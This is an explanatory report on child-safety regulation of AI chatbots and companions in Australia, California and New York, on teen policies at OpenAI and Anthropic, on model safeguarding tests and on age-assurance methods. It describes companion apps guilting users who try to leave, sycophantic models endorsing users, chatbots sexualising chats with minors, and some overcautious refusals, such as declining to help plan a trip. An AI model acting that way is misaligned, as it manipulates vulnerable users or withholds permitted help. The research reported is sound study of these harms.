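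| Chai | No referral to crisis support when a user mentioned self-harm; did not check outputs on all its models | Ended free chat with companions and required a subscription |
| Chub AI | No crisis referral; did not monitor inputs and outputs on all its models; no dedicated safety staff or moderators | Blocked Australian users |
| Nomi | No crisis referral; did not monitor inputs and outputs on all its models; no dedicated safety staff or moderators | Promised further age assurance |

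Chub AI and Nomi had also failed to red-team all the models they used, which would have meant deliberately trying to make each one produce harmful material. Chai and Nomi did not warn users that prompting for child sexual abuse material is a crime, and did not report such material to the police or child protection organisations.

The findings about models are the most relevant to frontier AI. A companion company may use several models for text, images and video, and can add another quickly. If it filters prompts to one model but not another, the service is only as safe as the unfiltered model. A frontier developer may have tested its model thoroughly but cannot know what persona, instructions or filters the companion company will add.

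eSafety welcomed the companies' responses as positive developments. They vary a good deal in what they do for children. Chai's subscription puts a payment between a child and the chatbot, which will deter many children, but paying doesn't prove that a user is an adult. Nomi had only made a promise. Chub AI's withdrawal removed an unsafe service without making it any safer for children elsewhere.

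Character.AI's removal of chat for under-18s is the hardest change to attribute to Australia. The company announced it in the same month it received eSafety's notice, but the American lawsuits were already under way. A few months later, as the codes were about to take effect, the company introduced age checks for Australian users, which is better evidence of Australian influence.

The answers described the companies' practices before the codes applied, so they show how little some companies had done voluntarily, but not that anyone broke the codes. Inman Grant said that relying on self-declared age was "no longer good enough" in Australia. eSafety did not report any fines.

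### App stores and search engines as enforcers

Reuters checked 50 AI services shortly before the March deadline and found that more than half had not announced any steps to comply. eSafety said it might act through the app stores and search engines that lead users to such services.

App stores give a regulator a practical way to reach companion apps. Many of the apps come from small foreign companies, and it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the country. Apple and Google have large Australian businesses and cannot easily ignore eSafety. If a store's terms require apps to obey local law, the store has grounds to remove an app that ignores the codes. eSafety's priorities for 2026 include making sure large gatekeepers enforce their own terms of service.

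The codes also require some app stores to check a user's age before letting them download an app rated 18+, although parts of this requirement did not start until September 9, 2026. Search engines must blur age-restricted images by default until a user logs in and confirms that they are an adult. Some of the age check requirements started on June 27.

The app store's check depends on the app's rating, so a companion app rated 12+, as Character.AI's once was, would not trigger it. A child can also reach many chatbots through a web browser, and removing a site from search results does not stop a child who already knows the address.

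This method gives Apple and Google some control over which AI services Australians can easily find. Google is an awkward choice for this role because its Gemini competes with many of the services it would police. The threat matters less to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have enough business at stake for eSafety to pressure them directly.

### The duty of care and "emotional intimacy"

In June 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney argued that the government should consider extending the under-16 ban to all chatbots and companions that "simulate emotional intimacy". "We took too long to act on social media," she said in *Chaney slams government dithering on AI policy* (2026), "and now we're making the same mistake with AI." She said the issues paper the government had just published on a digital duty of care fell short on the harms of AI chatbots.

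Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026) quotes Jeannie Paterson, who jointly runs an AI ethics centre at the University of Melbourne, on a related danger. Paterson said chatbots tend to agree with users and encourage them, so a conversation can become "more and more delusional".

Chaney had sought a ban, but in October the House of Representatives accepted a narrower amendment to the duty of care bill, with the government's support. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, the amendment extends the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct. Online services would have to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Children could still use chatbots, so TechRadar's *Australia government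 wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* overstates the measure when it describes a ban on chatbots that seek intimacy with users in general.

Going by Telecompaper's summary, much depends on the word "designed". If a 14-year-old tells an assistant about a quarrel and it replies kindly and suggests calling her friend, it is being warm without encouraging her to depend on it instead of people. A companion that says it feels abandoned when she goes out with friends comes much closer to the description. The hard cases are in between, because warmth and flattery can emerge from training without anyone at the company planning them, and a developer could say that it never designed its assistant to foster dependence. The Raines face a version of this dispute in California.

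The amendment also does not address some of Paterson's concern. A chatbot can reinforce a teenager's delusions by agreeing with them, without pretending to be a friend or discouraging other relationships. The Act's general duty may cover such cases, but the words about intimacy would not help much.

The House passed the bill on October 28, a Senate committee reported on it in November, and Parliament gave final approval on November 25. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) lists the law's main obligations. Companies must write a risk assessment every year, identify major design changes that create new harms, and do more to protect under-18s from pornography and from material on suicide and eating disorders. Users can opt out of algorithmic feeds.

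An annual timetable suits a social network better than a frontier assistant, whose main model may change several times a year. Adam's Law instead ties its assessment to major updates.

Australia may give outsiders a better view of what the companies do. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses "sock puppet identities", or fake accounts, and schemes for access to data, which California's legislators removed from Adam's Law. An investigator who used a fake account to pose as a 14-year-old for several weeks would learn things about a companion that its written policies might never reveal.

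According to *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026), the law is also meant to give users more ways to seek compensation for online harm. A family that could sue over a breach of the statutory duty might avoid the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product, but would probably still have to prove that the breach caused the harm.

The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), an exposure draft from September, would have repealed the scheme under which industry drafts the codes. If the repeal survived into the Act, a broader duty of care would eventually replace the rules that made companion companies check ages in 2026. That duty can cover harms the codes miss, but a company can tell much more easily whether it has blocked pornography than whether it has taken enough care.

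Some of the new powers started almost immediately. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that by early December eSafety could issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites "predominantly" designed or used to make fake nude images. A general-purpose assistant with an image generator would rarely fit that description, even if some people used it to make such images.

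### The critics and Albanese's reply

Opponents concentrated on free speech. The conservative opposition, the Coalition, said the September draft would give politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech" and leave too much to the communications minister (Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*). TechRadar's headline quotes critics who called the proposal an "Orwellian" system of censorship. The US government objected to "rigid, one-size-fits-all" design requirements and warned that vague duties would push companies to overhaul their services to avoid liability.

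Prime Minister Anthony Albanese denied that the law undermined free speech. Smalley reports that he told Parliament in October that Australians would be able to choose what they see, "rather than someone in the United States deciding". This is a reasonable answer for social media feeds, where the law gives users a new choice, but not for chatbots, because the intimacy provision limits what a company may offer a child even if the child wants it. The better defence is that the provision concerns a product's design and children's dependence on it, and leaves adults free to talk to any companion they like.

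The legal risk is smaller than in the United States. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and its courts recognise only an implied freedom of political communication. A company would struggle to argue that a chatbot's romantic messages are political communication, so the kind of challenge that stopped California's risk reports is unlikely to succeed in Australia.

### Has the under-16 rule worked?

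The evidence so far suggests that many children have got around the account rule. In the debate on the duty of care, the opposition MP Andrew Wallace, who was attacking the government's record, cited the eSafety Commissioner for the claim that 70% of children were still on social media. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which ages it covers, whether the children had accounts or only watched videos without one, and how much time they spent on social media compared with a year earlier.

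The government's actions also suggest that it was not satisfied with compliance. By August 2026, eight months after the rule began, it had proposed stronger enforcement, and Facebook and TikTok were under investigation, according to The Nightly's *Australia social media ban*. A Senate committee backed a bill that would double the maximum penalties and let eSafety demand documents from platforms and third parties. The committee acknowledged concerns that the power to demand documents was broad enough to reach children and their parents (MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026)). Still, enforcement problems do not settle whether the rule has helped children, since even a modest reduction in use could benefit some of them.

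It is unclear whether the under-16 rule pushed children towards chatbots, though this is plausible because the rule closes accounts on the largest social platforms and leaves most chatbots open. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and reported in March 2026, three months after the rule took effect, that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Only 8% had used a companion, which eSafety estimates is about 200,000 children.

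A single survey cannot show a change, and this one includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who kept their social media accounts. Britain is a rough comparison because its ban has not begun. The two countries' surveys used different questions and age groups, but the Australian numbers do not look unusual next to Ofcom's.

Comparing younger teenagers with Australia's older teenagers could provide a better test. If the account rule moved children to AI companions, companion use should have risen faster among 14- and 15-year-olds than among 16- and 17-year-olds after December 2025. The comparison would need care, because Character.AI, the best-known companion app, was closing its chat to everyone under 18 during the same months. A 15-year-old who lost Instagram may therefore have been unable to switch to Character.AI.

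## How models now behave with teenagers, and what tests have found

A company that offers the same chatbot in California, New York and Australia has to make it comply with all these rules. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) sorts chatbot rules into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep children away from a chatbot or stop it from producing certain material. Relational measures are meant to prevent unhealthy attachment to it. Accountability measures require the company to document what it does and answer to outsiders, for example through risk assessments, complaints systems and annual reports.

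Fraser and colleagues compared Australia's codes, the first chatbot laws in California and New York, and OpenAI's own policies. Australia had strong locks, blocks and accountability but few relational measures. OpenAI had the most sophisticated relational measures, but no regulator could enforce them and outsiders could not see how consistently OpenAI applied them. Adam's Law and New York's second law, which came later, regulate the relationship between chatbot and user much more extensively, with rules on flattery, chatbots claiming to have feelings, and emotional reliance.

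Relational rules are probably the hardest for a developer to follow. A filter can check one reply for pornography, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot over weeks without any reply that a filter would catch. The simplest relational measure is to remind users regularly that the chatbot is AI. Fraser and colleagues support such reminders because they cost little, but doubt they achieve much, since people can know they are talking to a machine and become attached to it anyway.

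### OpenAI's rules for under-18s

In December 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, and avoid talking down to them or treating them as adults. It should take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, graphic content, dangerous activities, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a teenager is in imminent danger, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

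OpenAI tightened these rules on August 18, 2026, when it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should no longer use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. All three restrictions have close counterparts in Adam's Law, which Newsom signed about three weeks later. It is hard to tell which influenced the other, because the bill had been public since March and OpenAI had helped shape the ballot measure that preceded it.

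The teenage version also reminds users to take breaks and discourages shortcuts on homework. If a student seems to want only the answer, ChatGPT can suggest Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the problem in steps. This homework guidance may affect more teenagers than the romance rule, because so many children use chatbots for schoolwork.

Ten weeks later OpenAI rewrote the whole Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. It is unclear whether the under-18 rules remain in their August form. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. OpenAI probably kept the under-18 rules, since it had just built a product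 on them, but it may have moved or reworded them.

Their place in the document matters because users can override many of the Model Spec's defaults by asking, and a rule against romantic language does little to protect a 15-year-old who can turn it off.

These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI has also begun publishing evidence of their actual behavior, by including under-18 test results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The areas it names are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. The list does not include emotional dependence or models' claims to have feelings, both of which the August rules address.

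Character.AI simply ended open-ended chat for under-18s, so it has much less need to teach a model how to talk to a lonely 14-year-old. Fraser and colleagues accept age limits but argue that companies should introduce them gradually and with notice, because some children will lose a chatbot they rely on.

Company rules can also allow chatbot behavior that legislators want to prevent. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Meta said it removed those passages after journalists asked about them. The episode is a good argument for accountability measures, since parents could not have objected to a rule they had never seen.

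### Where a company makes the change

A written rule affects a conversation only if the company builds it into the system. It can do so in at least four places.

| Method | How it works | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company adjusts the model itself, for example by rewarding some replies over others | Potentially everyone who uses the model |
| System prompt | The company gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts | Users whose accounts receive those instructions |
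| Classifier | Separate software checks messages or replies and can block them | Users whose messages or replies it stops |
| Routing | The company passes the conversation to a different model | Users who trigger the switch |

OpenAI routes users to a less emotive model when its software detects severe distress, as Fraser and colleagues describe. The weak point is detection, which OpenAI acknowledges is hard to do reliably.

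The choice of method also determines which protections carry over when another company builds an app on the same model. The app inherits the training, but usually not the system prompt or classifiers of the developer's own assistant. A developer can therefore make its own assistant safe for teenagers without doing the same for every companion app that runs on its model.

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each ask ChatGPT to play a boyfriend who has just come home after a month away. The under-18 rules do not apply to the adult, so the model can treat the request as ordinary fiction. If OpenAI has correctly placed the 15-year-old in the teenage version, the model should decline the role and might offer to write about two friends reuniting instead. OpenAI could train the model to decline such roles whenever a system prompt identifies the user as a minor, and use a classifier to block any romantic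 reply the model still produces.

On Character.AI, the 15-year-old should not be able to start the conversation, but on an app that accepts any birthdate a user enters, both users could talk to the AI boyfriend.

The case is harder if the 15-year-old wants to practise asking a classmate out. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and developmental psychology experts excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Both groups saw some benefit in rehearsing real relationships, as long as the conversation suited the user's age. They also preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals. A model that strictly follows OpenAI's August rule could suggest what to say, but might have to avoid playing the classmate.

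### The same distress, all at once or a little at a time

Developers report large improvements in how their models respond to distress. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% with GPT-5. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites these figures but argues that evaluations often make the user's distress too obvious. People frequently mention their troubles in passing while asking for help with something else.

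To test this, the researchers worked with three mental health support workers in London on nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. Each scenario contains five worrying remarks. In the mildest depression scenario, the user mentions keeping to themselves, a foggy head, little appetite, low motivation and poor sleep. The researchers intended each remark to fall short of a crisis, but they meant the five together to cause concern.

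The user sends the same 21 messages in every version, asking for help with everyday tasks such as replying to a friend, cooking pasta and working out a budget. In one version, all five remarks come in the last message. In another, the user makes one remark in the first message and another in every fifth message after that. A control version leaves the remarks out.

Two of the support workers decided how strongly a model should respond in each scenario. The levels on their scale, from weakest to strongest, were ignoring the distress, expressing sympathy, gently suggesting that the user seek support, firmly telling the user to do so, and putting the user's safety ahead of the task. The two workers agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower expectation in the other three. Spreading the remarks out changed only one worker's expectation, in one scenario.

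The researchers tested six models in June and July 2026, in more than 7,400 conversations, and scored the reply to the 21st message.

| Model | Met the workers' standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, together | At least suggested support, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
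| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

All six models responded more weakly when the remarks were spread out. GPT-5.5 still suggested support in most of those conversations, but usually less firmly than the workers wanted. It put safety ahead of the task in 31% of conversations when the remarks came together, but in only one of 270 when they were spread out. The share of conversations in which Grok 4.3 ignored the distress rose from 1% to 57%.

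The researchers had edited the combined remarks to read naturally as one message, and this rewording caused part of the gap for GPT-5.5 and Grok. When they repeated the experiment with the original wording, the gap narrowed for those two models, but all six models still showed one.

Two features of the scoring also call for some caution. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies, so the grades might have been biased towards Claude models. One of the researchers independently graded 80 replies and closely agreed with Sonnet's grades, which makes a large bias less likely. More importantly, only the last reply counted. A model that had told the user to see a doctor five messages earlier, but hadn't mentioned it again, could score as badly as one that had never raised the problem. Such cases may explain some of the gap.

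Peart and colleagues suggest that company guidelines may explain some of the differences between models, though their study cannot confirm this. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and to volunteer information they would want. In its Model Spec of December 2025, OpenAI told the model not to override what a user had asked for, which could discourage it from bringing up sleep when a user wanted help with a budget. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using earlier conversations and other context to understand what people want. That might help the model recognize scattered signs of distress, but OpenAI added it after the main tests.

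### What this means for crisis protocols

The study does not show that any company broke a law on crisis protocols. California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law require a response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and none of the remarks in the study mentions either. Psychosis and domestic abuse do not trigger those duties by themselves. An operator could therefore comply with both laws even if its chatbot missed almost every scattered warning in the study.

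The researchers also tested the models through OpenRouter, a third-party service that connects software to many companies' models, with no system prompt and with extended reasoning turned off. The tests therefore left out the instructions, classifiers and memory that ChatGPT and other consumer apps add, any of which could change the result. The scripted user writes like a young person but pays rent and never gives an age, so the study provides little evidence about protections for minors.

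Research on suicidal language is closer to what the statutes cover. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 52% of implicit ones. In another study, assistants intervened appropriately 88% of the time when a single prompt contained all the user's messages, and 50% of the time when the same messages formed a five-turn conversation. The single prompt also told the assistant to consider everything the user had said, so the format was not the only difference. A company that tests its protocol only with explicit statements could overestimate how often it works.

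Peart and colleagues studied conversations in which a model has to notice that something is wrong before the user says so. In Adam Raine's case, as his parents describe it, OpenAI's software had already flagged hundreds of his messages, so the dispute is mainly about what the company should have done after it detected the danger.

### Tests of companion apps

Companion apps pose a different problem because they sell emotional attachment. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined five popular ones in November 2025: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. A researcher followed a script in each app, from creating an account to buying and cancelling a subscription. Other team members then marked up recordings of the sessions.

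The researchers recorded 187 cases in which the apps presented information or choices in a manipulative way, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" to decline. They also recorded 171 examples of humanlike design. Characters spoke of a connection with the user very soon after they met. Linky and HiWaifu showed sexualised content on their opening screens. When a researcher said they planned to delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and added that it would miss the user.

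Several of these practices closely resemble conduct that the new state laws restrict for minors. Connecticut's restrictions cover simulated loneliness when a child wants to leave. Three of the five apps let users reach higher levels in their relationship with a character, which resembles the points or rewards that Colorado bars operators from offering known minors for using a chatbot.

However, Rauh and colleagues tested ordinary new accounts, not accounts registered to teenagers, and their counts do not show how often a typical user would see each practice. A teenager who lied about their age might well have seen the same practices. Nomi was one of the four companies that Australia's regulator had found without robust age checks.

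### Evidence from young people's own conversations

Yu and colleagues used 253 conversations donated by 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Most crisis protocol laws resemble the parents' approach, because an explicit statement triggers the duty. The scattered remarks in the study by Peart and colleagues call for the experts' approach, which is harder to write into a statute and to audit.

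Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some users described comfort and a chance to practise difficult conversations. Others described dependence, trouble at school, and characters that drifted into romantic or sexual roles the user did not want. Users felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial, which supports the doubts about reminding users that they are talking to an AI. The researchers could not verify anyone's age. Because they searched for posts about attachment and overuse, their results cannot show how common these problems are.

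The posts also suggest a possible downside of the new rules, because users were distressed when a service changed or a companion forgot things about them. Turning memory off by default, as Adam's Law requires for children, may make new attachments less likely, but a teenager who is already attached could feel it as a loss.

Neither study can show whether the protections of 2026 work, because the young people were describing earlier or unrestricted products. Namvarpour and colleagues cite other research in which chatbots continued sexualised conversations after users disclosed that they were minors. To find out whether ChatGPT for Teens does better, a tester would need to spend weeks using an account that OpenAI treats as a teenager's, since dependence does not develop in a single session.

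### Which changes reached adults

After several deaths and episodes of psychosis allegedly involving ChatGPT, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's warmth and personality for users of every age. Many users objected, and some reported a sense of loss. OpenAI then restored some of these features while strengthening its safeguards, as Fraser and colleagues recount. Replika had faced a similar reaction when it tried to reduce users' dependence. A company with separate versions for teenagers and adults can avoid this conflict by restricting the product for minors and keeping it warm for paying adults.

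When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the under-18 version until the user proves they are an adult, so some adults will get the teenage rules. New York's second law will have a similar effect on adults who have not gone through an age check.

It is harder to say where models now refuse too much. The study by Peart and colleagues includes one small example, a conversation in which a model declined to help plan a weekend trip after the user's first message showed severe warning signs. Pausing to check on the user may have been sensible, but refusing to help could deprive an isolated person of time with a friend.

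The study's main scores would not reveal this problem, because a response stronger than the workers expected still met the standard. A model that stopped every task to discuss the user's wellbeing would score 100%. Claude Opus 5's results are therefore good evidence that it notices distress, but not that it leaves people alone when they are merely tired. Peart and colleagues recommend adding conversations in which the user makes mild remarks that are not worrying, even taken together.

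The law gives companies little reason to avoid excessive caution. New York can penalise an operator whose chatbot flatters a minor or claims to have emotions, but not one whose chatbot gives a cold or useless answer. Companies that want to avoid liability will tend to accept more unnecessary refusals, at least for users they have not confirmed as adults.

### Flattery, dependence and alignment

Limits on flattery and dependence overlap with a central aim of alignment research, which is to make AI systems serve what people actually want rather than whatever wins their approval or attention. Knox and colleagues suggest that many harmful traits of AI companions come from training or designing them for the wrong goal, such as time spent in the app. They distinguish what a person wants in the moment from what that person wants on reflection. For example, a friend who gives a cigarette to someone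 trying to quit smoking satisfies an immediate desire but isn't really helping. Their article proposes these causes for researchers to test and does not establish them.

Evidence suggests that flattery by AI models is a problem for adults as well as children. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving others. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, those who used an assistant designed to be sycophantic became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. A model that flattered less would probably give better advice to users of any age.

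Whether child protection law produces such a model depends on whether companies change the model's training or only teenagers' accounts. If a developer trains the flattery out, adults also benefit, as do users of other companies' apps built on the model. If it only adds an instruction or classifier to teenagers' accounts, the model may still flatter users wherever those safeguards are missing. New York's rule encourages the narrower change because it lets companies leave the flattery in place for users whose age checks show they are adults.

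The rules also focus on the most visible forms of the problem, such as praise. A model can stop praising a teenager's essay and still agree with the teenager's false belief about a classmate. Developers can remove compliments fairly easily, but teaching a model to disagree at the right moment is harder because the model has to judge when the user is wrong.

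## Age checks and identity systems at AI companies

A version of ChatGPT for teenagers protects only the teenagers OpenAI identifies. Companies can establish a user's age in about half a dozen ways, and the choice affects how easily a child can get through, how many adults the company mistakes for children, and how much personal data all users hand over. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that online services are deploying age-check systems widely for the first time.

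### How each method works

With self-declaration, users enter a birthdate or tick a box to state their age at sign-up. This collects almost no data, and a child can get past it by entering an earlier birth year.

In age prediction, a company's software estimates whether a user is a minor from how they use their account. It compares the account with those of users whose ages are known, produces a score, and treats the user as a minor if the score passes a threshold. Nobody has to show a document, but the software has to analyse the behaviour of adults as well as children.

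Facial age estimation starts with a live selfie. The software checks that the camera is pointing at a real person and not a photograph, then estimates an age from the face without needing to identify the person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says in its *LGBT Q&A* (2026) that most of the specialist firms upload the picture to their own servers. One of them, Yoti, says it permanently deletes the image as soon as it has an estimate. EFF warns that the background of a leaked selfie could reveal where someone is.

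In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software reads the birthdate, looks for signs of forgery and usually compares the portrait with a selfie. This gives strong evidence of age, but whoever runs the check may also see the user's name, address and document number.

A cryptographic proof can show a website that someone is an adult without revealing their name or birthdate. A trusted body, such as a licensing agency, checks the person's birthdate once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a website requests proof of age, the phone produces a mathematical proof that the signed birthdate is early enough, and the website can verify the signature. The method still depends on an initial document check and on the right person holding the phone.

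Finally, an operating system or app store can send an age signal, so that the chatbot's operator never has to ask.

| Method | What it collects | Who usually holds it | Position in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Birthdate | AI company | Proposed rules reject a user's claim to be an adult |
| Age prediction | Account activity | AI company | Proposed rules allow it |
| Facial estimation | Selfie or video | Specialist firm | Proposed rules allow it, with safeguards against fake images |
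| Document check | ID image, often a selfie | Specialist firm | Proposed rules allow it, but not as the only option |
| Cryptographic proof | A yes or no answer | Credential stays with the user | Proposed rules allow it |
| Age signal | Age bracket | Operating system provider holds the birthdate | The main evidence of age under the Digital Age Assurance Act |

### California moves the question to the phone

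Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act in October 2025, the Legislature amended it in September 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), requires an operating system with an account setup feature to ask for the age or birthdate of the device's main user. The person answering must be an adult or the user's parent. The system then places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

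When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the signal. A developer that deliberately ignores the signal still counts as knowing the user's age range, including on its website when the user logs in there from the same device. Before July 1, 2027, owners of older devices must be given a way to enter an age.

The act does not require Apple or Google to check the answer, so the signal is often a self-declaration made to a phone company instead of a chatbot company. This is an improvement when a parent sets up a phone for a nine-year-old, since the child cannot pick a new birthdate in each app. It helps much less when a 16-year-old sets up her own laptop and claims to be an adult, because every app then receives the same false answer.

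A developer must use its own information instead if that information is "clear and convincing", such as an age a parent entered in a family account. It is less certain whether a user's remark about seventh grade in a conversation would qualify. Developers and operating system providers that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong signal. Otherwise, the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

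The signal contains no name, and companies may not pass it to others for purposes the act does not require. But it will not reach every chatbot session, because the act exempts providers of freely modifiable operating systems, such as most versions of Linux, and because someone who uses a chatbot only through a browser may never download its app.

### The Attorney General's rules for everyone else

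For users without a signal, Adam's Law requires the operator to reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, a standard taken from SB 976, California's 2024 social media statute. The California Department of Justice's *Text of Proposed Regulations*, published in May 2026, explains what the standard would mean.

Under the proposal, a company could not rely on a user's claim to be an adult, on its terms of service, or on a payment method that children can use. If a check was inconclusive, the company could not treat the user as an adult. It could accept government identification but would also have to offer another method. Users could appeal and would receive a written explanation. The company could collect only the data it needed for the check, could not use it for anything else, and would have to delete it immediately afterwards.

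An age signal would satisfy the same rules. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that a company that receives a signal showing the user is an adult need not check further, unless it has clear and convincing information that the user is under 18. A company therefore could not rely on the age a teenager states on a chatbot's website, but could generally rely on a signal based on the age she entered on her laptop.

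The privacy group EPIC supports the proposal and told the state that the rules would protect children without compromising users' privacy or constitutional rights (EPIC 2026). Eichen and Leong say Colorado's draft rules would accept largely the same methods, so they expect one system to satisfy both states.

Operators may have to start determining ages before they know exactly which methods are good enough. The department has to adopt the rules by January 1, 2027, the day the age duty in Adam's Law begins. The public comment period ended on June 30, and the department is reviewing the comments, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). A separate state office then has up to 30 working days to review the rules.

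### OpenAI's prediction and appeal

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when they are active, and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics people talk about. OpenAI does not disclose how much weight each signal carries, but an adult who asks for help with school algebra late in the afternoon could plausibly look like a teenager.

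The age prediction can override the birthdate someone gave at sign-up. If a new prediction suggests that an existing user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to the teenage version and tells the user by email and in ChatGPT. The account stays open, but with that version's restrictions on role-play and other content.

An adult who wants to leave OpenAI's under-18 experience can verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The user may cover the ID number. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birthdate or an estimated age. Once a user has verified, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. Adults can therefore end the continuing analysis of their behaviour by disclosing their face or documents once, if verification is available for their account.

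The rules are stricter in Italy, where ChatGPT users must verify their age and OpenAI can deactivate the account of anyone who misses the deadline. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* describes how users can restore a deactivated account by verifying through Stripe, a payments company. That check doesn't remove the teenage protections, so an adult who wants them removed has to verify again with Persona.

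### Other companies

Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. In some American states, app stores now have to verify users' ages and share the result with developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Claude's mobile app uses this information to block minors. Anthropic cannot correct errors in it, so an adult wrongly listed as a minor because their parents once set up a family account has to ask Apple or Google to fix it.

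Anthropic also looks for signs that existing users are underage. In December 2025, it announced that it would flag suspected minors and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. Under a later policy, Anthropic can ask these users to prove their age through Yoti, using a selfie or another method, according to SQ Magazine (2026). Mistaking an adult for a minor is more serious here than at OpenAI, because the adult may lose the whole service instead of some features.

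Google infers ages for some accounts from signals such as searches and the kinds of YouTube videos people watch. It is less clear how much Google relies on these inferences for Gemini. Biometric Update's headline *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* compares OpenAI's system to Google's. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona's, to enforce its ban on open-ended chat for minors.

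### Why a good predictor flags so many adults

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These numbers are invented because neither of OpenAI's descriptions includes an error rate.

The predictor flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. A third of the people it flags are therefore adults, even though it classifies 95% of adults correctly, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If only 2% of accounts belonged to minors, the same predictor would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults.

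The company can move the threshold, but fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other. Keeping the 10% share of minors, the trade might look like this:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 97% of minors, flags 12% of adults) | 97,000 | 3,000 | 108,000 | 53% |
| Middle (90% and 5%) | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
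| Lenient (75% and 1%) | 75,000 | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

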